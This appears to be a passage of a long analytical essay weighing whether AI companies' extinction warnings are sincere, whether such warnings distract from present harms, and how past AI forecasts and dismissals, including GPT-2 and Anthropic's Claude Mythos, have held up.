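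In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI asked European officials not to classify general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, which would have brought much heavier duties. *Time* published documents showing this in June 2023, weeks after Altman had asked the U.S. Senate for a licensing agency. Google and Microsoft had made the same argument. Later that year the French company Mistral fought strict rules for general-purpose models, but this didn't contradict its leaders' statements, because they had never claimed to fear extinction.

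California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI had opposed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In August 2025, it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. OpenAI said this would avoid duplicate rules, which is a fair concern, but the change would also have left California with less power over the company.

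New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. An Anthropic co-founder had criticized the version legislators passed in June as too broad and worried about smaller companies. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version, Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate AI laws in each state, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave personally, together with his wife. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to Trump's main political committee.

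In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, and a committee linked to the group spent money to help Bores. Meta had set up its own committees and planned to spend about $65 million on state elections that year. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around $3 million on federal lobbying, and Meta spent about $26 million.

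Meta's spending is weak evidence about whether AI warnings are sincere, because Zuckerberg has mostly reassured people. He doesn't emphasize the danger, and he opposes rules against it.

OpenAI's record fits its warnings worst. It asked for a powerful regulator in Washington while trying to soften rules in Brussels and Sacramento, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against a legislator whose law the company ended up supporting. A person who thinks AI might kill everyone would probably accept some overlapping state rules while waiting for Congress, though they might still oppose a badly written law or prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. Leading the Future says that it wants a national framework too. Halving the odds that the warnings are sincere, as in the worked example, seems reasonable for OpenAI as a company, but it would be unfair to apply the same factor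 to an OpenAI safety researcher who had no say in Brockman's donations.

Anthropic's lobbying is more consistent with its warnings, since it supported laws that bind Anthropic. But the donation was a small sacrifice. Investors valued the company at $380 billion that month, so giving $20 million was like someone worth $100,000 giving about $5. Antagonizing the government probably cost Anthropic more than the donation did, and a company interested only in profit would have had good reason to do what Brockman did.

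### Why a believer might keep building

All these acts are small compared with the obvious alternative, which is to stop. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that AI's leaders warn of a risk to humanity while demanding enormous amounts of capital, subsidized energy and looser environmental oversight to build the technology faster. Many people naturally conclude that nobody who believed the warnings would behave this way.

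That conclusion also assumes that stopping would reduce the danger, which the executives deny. Suppose Amodei thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic carries on, 22% if it quits and less careful companies hire its staff and take its customers, and 5% if every company slows down. Someone with those beliefs should keep building and call for a general slowdown, which is roughly what Amodei does. If he instead thought that Anthropic's presence made other companies hurry, and that the chance would fall to 17% without it, he should quit, even though he would still put the risk of carrying on at 20%.

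The argument therefore depends on the difference between two numbers that nobody can observe, and Amodei profits from the answer he gives. But others share his view of the pressure to race. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

Amodei argues in his September essay that not building AI would mean losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian governments. He adds in the second essay that Anthropic can improve the other companies by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, for instance, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. His account is believable, but he cites no one else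 who confirms it.

Anthropic's own history supports both sides. By summer 2022 it had a working version of Claude, months before ChatGPT came out, and it held the model back partly for fear of setting off a race. The decision was expensive, and Anthropic made it before it had much of a public reputation to protect, so it is probably better evidence of sincerity than the delay of 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and started a race anyway, and Anthropic learned that restraint by one developer might achieve little. By the following spring, Anthropic was less careful about encouraging a race. To raise money, it was telling potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

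A frightened company that accepts the race argument and a greedy one that uses it as an excuse would both stay in the race, so staying doesn't show which kind Anthropic is. But the frightened company would welcome a binding rule that slowed everyone down, since it would remove the reason for racing, while the greedy one would object to each actual rule. OpenAI's lobbying looks more like the greedy company's behavior, although state laws about publishing safety plans would hardly have slowed anyone, and no American law can bind a Chinese developer.

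A company that believed its warnings would also say in advance what would make it stop, and let someone else judge whether that had happened. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He doesn't name a test result that would convince him, and the decision would rest largely with people who have reasons to continue. He can't blame shareholder pressure either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board.

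A frightened company would also avoid pushing the technology forward faster than it had to. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore try to stay a close second, keeping much of its influence while doing less to speed everyone up. Instead, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on that process, which is consistent with the plan only if he sincerely wants the limit.

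The most direct test of whether a company believes its warnings would be a competitor's offer to slow down. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and the slowdown could be enforced. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". Anthropic gives up nothing by making this suggestion while nobody accepts it. If OpenAI and Google proposed a six-month halt to new training runs, with inspectors in every data center, Anthropic would have to agree or explain its refusal.

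## Do the warnings draw attention away from present harms?

A company that believes its warnings and spends money acting on them can still do harm by issuing them, if people who hear about extinction pay less attention to the harms AI is already causing. Many critics say this is happening.

In a 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that helps to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". As an example, they cite promises that AI executives made to President Biden that summer, which they call toothless and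 too concerned with theoretical catastrophes. The promises were voluntary, but they included marking AI-generated content and researching bias and privacy.

Timnit Gebru, Bender and two co-authors had made a similar complaint in their reply to the pause letter of March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but thought its hype steered the discussion towards imagined digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

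AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making, published a newer version of the argument in April 2026. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with older industries such as cigarette makers, which responded to damaging evidence by asking for more research. Meta and YouTube still argue this way, and in a March 2026 trial over addictive design, their experts called the evidence against their products too weak. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with dangers that haven't happened yet, which makes current problems look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they are building.

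Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In a September 2023 speech, she repeated the words of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. He adds that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. However, the Commission did not formally propose delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems until November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and it justified the delay as necessary for competitiveness.

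Kayser-Bril also writes, not quite accurately, that official documents before 2023, including American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. A White House report of October 2016 mentioned the possibility that superintelligent machines could drive humans extinct, but advised that such worries should have little effect on current policy. The greater attention to extinction since then supports Kayser-Bril's view that it moved up the agenda, but doesn't show that other issues lost attention.

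### What the warnings could displace

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues explain how one worry can push out another, which critics often assert without explanation. Three of the four work at Canadian universities and the other is a Google vice president. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time and funders have to choose what to support. People also pay attention to what others are paying attention to, so a whole society can fix on one subject.

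They add that a rule written for one danger can get in the way of dealing with another. A ban on publishing powerful models, for example, might help keep a superintelligence under control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They would still fund some research on extinction, but they object to making it a global priority.

The warnings could displace public concern, press coverage, research money or legislators' time, and evidence about one of these is of little use for judging the others. For example, a voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a committee hearing on extinction takes up time that legislators could have spent on deepfakes.

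Even if legislators' time is limited, the warnings don't necessarily reduce attention to present harms, because the time might come from other subjects, such as farm subsidies. Suppose a legislature used to hold ten hearings a year on AI, eight of them about present harms. After the warnings it holds thirty, with twelve about present harms. The share has fallen from 80% to 40%, but the number has risen by half. Critics could still be right that the warnings did damage. If ChatGPT alone would have led to twenty hearings, sixteen of them about present harms, then the warnings led to four fewer hearings on present harms. The dispute is hard to settle by counting because nobody can observe how many hearings there would have been without the warnings.

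Calling the warnings a distraction also assumes that the danger deserves less attention than it gets. Richards and colleagues seem to recognize this, since they spend much of their essay arguing that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could accept everything they write about limited attention and still conclude that legislators should spend more time on that risk.

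### An experiment with 10,800 people

The best evidence so far is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups.

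Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines frightened people somewhat, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The table lists every effect on those ratings that Hoes and Gilardi report. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance, so the values in the last column are adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

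| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
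| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects run against the distraction claim, though only the February one is significant after adjustment. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly misses the significance threshold. People who had read about extinction seemed to think that bias or misinformation would matter less if it occurred. This result best supports the distraction claim, but the June experiment didn't reproduce it. The June effect and its P value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May is hard to reconcile with the June data.

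Participants in June also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people have a limited amount of worry about AI, so that fearing extinction leaves them less worried about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying it "simply is not true" that existential risks distract from immediate harms. The experiments can't support that claim. Participants could rate both kinds of danger a ten, but an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Participants also saw five headlines in one sitting rather than years of coverage.

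Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, so their results also can't show what readers lose when one story replaces another. For example, when a newspaper prints a story about extinction in place of one about a wrongful arrest, its readers never learn of the arrest.

Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open the effects on funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

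### The argument premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to test it. Most of them are academics, but Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, so he isn't neutral. They built the argument from sources such as the 2023 *Nature* editorial and Gebru's remarks at a conference that June, where she called talk of extinction a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies.

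In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. They ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

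They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, and that extra money could also pay for work on present harms. This seems right as far as it goes, since investors could see a popular product and didn't need warnings about AI to persuade them.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in policy debates, but argue that executives had power and money long before they discussed extinction risk, and that those in other industries have usually used both to play risks down. They concede that executives who push for self-regulation can distract from current harms, but attribute this to ordinary commercial behavior.

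Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on how companies frame the discussion is the weakest part of their paper. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and OpenAI's contracts that discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment that he could hardly ignore, and a company can silence its employees about all kinds of harm while its chief executive talks publicly about the distant future. Their point that frightened legislators may regulate more is stronger.

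As for laws, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and that Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples are weaker evidence now, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and by the end of that year California and New York had both passed laws on catastrophic risk. But legislators also kept working on present harms. In May 2025 Trump signed a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes.

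Swoboda and colleagues object to the second premise mainly on the grounds that attention isn't always zero-sum, and a rule aimed at one kind of risk may help with another. They allow that there could be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think this achieves little. They conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

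That verdict is fair to the argument as written, but critics don't need all four effects. If talk of extinction drew legislators' attention to future AI, that alone could be a serious distraction, even if it attracted no investment. Richards and colleagues' argument depends only on attention being limited and the public talking a great deal about extinction, and doesn't involve executives.

### Newspapers, grants and laws

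News coverage up to late 2024 gave extinction much less space than the critics feared. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to sort the harms they described. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, about half covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation, a third covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7.2% covered existential risk.

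Environmental harm received far less coverage, at 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets gave existential risk the most coverage (9.1%) and the environment very little (0.7%). This could be an example of distraction, but those outlets might have ignored the environment anyway. The researchers also couldn't collect most paywalled articles, and the exact categories the model assigned often differed from those chosen by human coders.

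*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, found that 20% of American articles about AI's harms covered safety failures and limitations. This figure is easy to misuse because the category includes both human extinction and chatbots that make mistakes. Within this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction, and left-leaning outlets about unreliable products.

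Coverage of AI used more alarming language after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles using language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that language of warning became three times as common. But articles that warn about deepfakes count towards that increase as much as articles that warn about extinction.

The evidence on money is thinner. Some well-known groups that work on present harms received larger grants after the warnings of spring 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also gave Gebru's institute a larger annual grant that month than it had before. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more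 than $200 million for work on AI's current effects.

A few grants to famous organizations can't show what happened to the rest of the field, and those organizations might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of research on AI catastrophe, also pays for malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, so the money for its AI grants might otherwise have gone to those causes rather than to research on bias.

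*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to a systematic comparison, but it compares research on biased algorithms with work on the moral status of robots rather than on extinction. The two fields publish at similar rates but differ substantially in funding and policy influence. The paper doesn't conclude that one field displaced the other.

The British House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In the United States, federal documents don't show a government preoccupied with rogue AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills and executive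 orders. It counted how many mentioned each risk and how many of those also described detailed measures against it.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
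| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fraud appears in four times as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals. However, critics could point out that dangerous capabilities and weapons, two categories that include some of the catastrophes companies warn about, both appear more often than discrimination. Jobs and the environment get very little attention, but so does loss of control.

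These counts give a minor bill that never passes the same weight as a major executive order. They also leave out general laws against fraud and discrimination, which apply to AI without naming it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the classifying, and Hung and colleagues recommend more extensive checks on its work. The biggest limitation here is that the counts are reported as one total for all six years, so they can't show whether discrimination received relatively less attention after the extinction statement.

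Nobody seems to have counted the hours legislative committees spent on each kind of harm before and after a major warning, the stories editors turned down, or the grant applications funders rejected. Coxon's resignation offers a good chance to do some of this, because its timing did not depend on news about bias or deepfakes. Researchers could count the stories about present harms that AI reporters at the largest newspapers wrote in the two months before 8 September 2026 and the two months after. They could do the same with hearings in Congress, allowing for the election recess. If stories and hearings about present harms fell well below their usual numbers, critics would have much better evidence of distraction than they have now.

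## How earlier warnings and earlier dismissals have held up

How much attention the warnings deserve depends partly on whether earlier ones came true. It is fairer to compare what every warning or dismissal predicted, and by when, with what happened than to quote the other side's worst prediction, as each camp likes to do. Many famous predictions about AI are hard to score because they had no date.

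### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text, but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that it feared "malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam. It didn't mention extinction or call the model too dangerous to release. The company acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision" to hold the model back. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among the authors.

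Newspapers were less restrained. The *Guardian* reported that GPT-2's creators thought it might be too dangerous to release, and most people remember this version. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model also had defenders outside the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

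In May OpenAI began releasing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 while outside researchers studied them. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. The researchers found that the model's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles. But *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had already reproduced the full model. OpenAI published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

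People who thought OpenAI was being overcautious about GPT-2 were right. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, and no flood of fake news followed. But OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect, which came with stronger models. In May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that were using its models to write posts and comments, though these campaigns had reached few people.

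### Claude Mythos

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld a model for a much more specific reason. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic claimed that AI could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It expected other developers to reach this level soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

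Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about fifty organizations so they could repair their software first, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities".

Many people doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Emily Bender's complaint to the BBC about "unsubstantiated claims of power" was reasonable in April, because Anthropic was asking the public to trust its account of a model that few outsiders could use. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, let Mythos examine his code. He expected a long list of flaws but got one minor one, and he called Mythos an extremely successful marketing stunt.

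The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model within weeks. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes Mythos as "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

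The simulated company had no security staff defending it, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, concluded that the question was still unsettled. A month later the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

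Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that one update to its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos. Its earlier work with Anthropic's previous model had led to 22 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had been skeptical of the launch, called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). In June, Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) that a U.S. official had confirmed that the model found weaknesses in classified government systems.

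In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, collected the public evidence. It separated finding security flaws from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch thought Mythos's practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. It concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

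The most critical review came in November from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year. Attackers were known to have used two of them. Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings in its own register but marked only 217 as fixed, 15 of them fixed since September. By then Stenberg's team had received 34 more public reports about curl. It had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet judged nine.

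These figures count against Anthropic's promise to help defenders more than against its claims about the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, quotes Anthropic as saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A slow repair is weak evidence of how good the model was at finding the flaw. The register also can't be a full count of repairs, since Mozilla alone reported more than 217. And if defenders hear about a flaw first and fix it, attackers should rarely get to use it. The rejected curl reports are more damaging because they suggest that some of the 37,966 findings aren't flaws. However, curl has been checked so thoroughly that most of what is left to find there may be false alarms.

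Anthropic's claim about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws has held up well. Its claim about the model's ability to find them was true but overstated its advantage over earlier models, and Graham's figure of tens of thousands remains unproven. The warning of severe consequences hasn't been fairly tested, because Anthropic kept the model from the general public. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* points out that the lack of visible disasters could also mean that safeguards are working, that most break-ins stay hidden, that criminals are slow to change their methods, or that nobody else had caught up yet.

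### The jobs forecast and other missed dates

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. U.S. unemployment was then a little over 4%. Nothing close to this had happened by May 2026, the start of his range, which runs to May 2030.

Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues studied payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. That autumn, however, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the overall American labor market. A year later, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whose review of forecasts appears below, still saw no large effect on employment. So Amodei may have been right about which jobs would suffer first, but unemployment would have to rise very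 quickly to reach his figures. He later explained that he meant parts of jobs, which makes his forecast harder to score, since someone still holds a job that is half automated.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still hire radiologists, who also do much besides reading scans. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) notes that Hinton has admitted the mistake.

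AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this prediction and eleven others. By August 2026 it had settled five. The only one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code.

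Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and forecasts can miss in different ways. The date Amodei gave in his prediction about code was too early, but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Hinton made a different kind of error, misjudging what hospitals would do with the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption explains fairly well why radiologists are still in demand and why the labor market has stayed calm.

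### The dismissals

In 2023, many people called ChatGPT "glorified autocomplete". The phrase is partly accurate, because developers first train language models to predict the next word. But predicting words well can require much more than remembering which ones go together. Robert Wright explains in an excerpt from his book *The God Test* (Fortune, 2026) that nobody gives a language model a dictionary, yet it develops its own way of representing what words mean as its predictions improve.

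People who used the phrase rarely said what such a system would never do, which makes their claim hard to score. On a natural reading, they meant that it could rearrange what people had already written but not work out anything new, and that turned out to be wrong. After the Navier-Stokes proof in September 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a proof-checking program verified the result. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed, also with AI. Nobody had written these proofs before, so no AI could have copied them. A critic can still maintain that the models understand nothing, but very little follows from that about what they can do.

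Ed Zitron, perhaps the most widely cited AI skeptic, attacked the business rather than the technology. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by the programmer Dan Luu, reviews his record. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and by another 30% in the first half of 2026. This counts against his claim that Meta could no longer grow, though he never said when the company would die.

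A dismissal from October 2026 is harder to judge. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), published by the British campaign group Pull The Plug, Ioan Marc Jones wrote that there was no evidence for recursive self-improvement.

If he meant that AI played no part in building AI, he was wrong, since AI companies were already using it to write most of their code. If he meant that this was not yet speeding up progress, Google DeepMind agreed with him that month. Decrypt reported in October that the company saw no significant acceleration in its own work, and that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in its recent gains.

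Both statements may be true if the help became much more useful in the autumn, or if it improved particular models without changing the overall pace. The October statement deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it came with measurements and made the company look less exciting, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about a product he sells.

METR's results from November suggest that Jones's position will get harder to defend. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, including the kind of work AI researchers do. The results are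 therefore evidence for something Jones said there was no evidence for, although a model that can do these tasks would not necessarily speed up a whole laboratory, where researchers may still wait weeks for an experiment to finish.

### Todd's scoring of forecasts

The broadest comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk. "Superforecasters" here are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

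| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
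| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and economic output | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic about its pace. Todd judges that they were only slightly so, since the advances they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

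Todd had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like Navier-Stokes by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such results, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Several rows of the table are closely related, since a model that gets better at reasoning will improve at both mathematics and programming. The six successes are therefore weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. AI has also improved fastest on tests with clear right answers. The comparison is still strong evidence against the idea that company leaders invent AI's abilities to impress investors, because an investor who had believed them and allowed some extra time would have done better than one who trusted the superforecasters.

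Some people who worry about AI expected it to advance faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and although Todd gives a similar figure of 70% to 90%, he took it from their blog, so it is not an independent check. Critics can fairly say the scenario was too fast, but it was much closer than the forecasts of the researchers who expected to wait until 2054.

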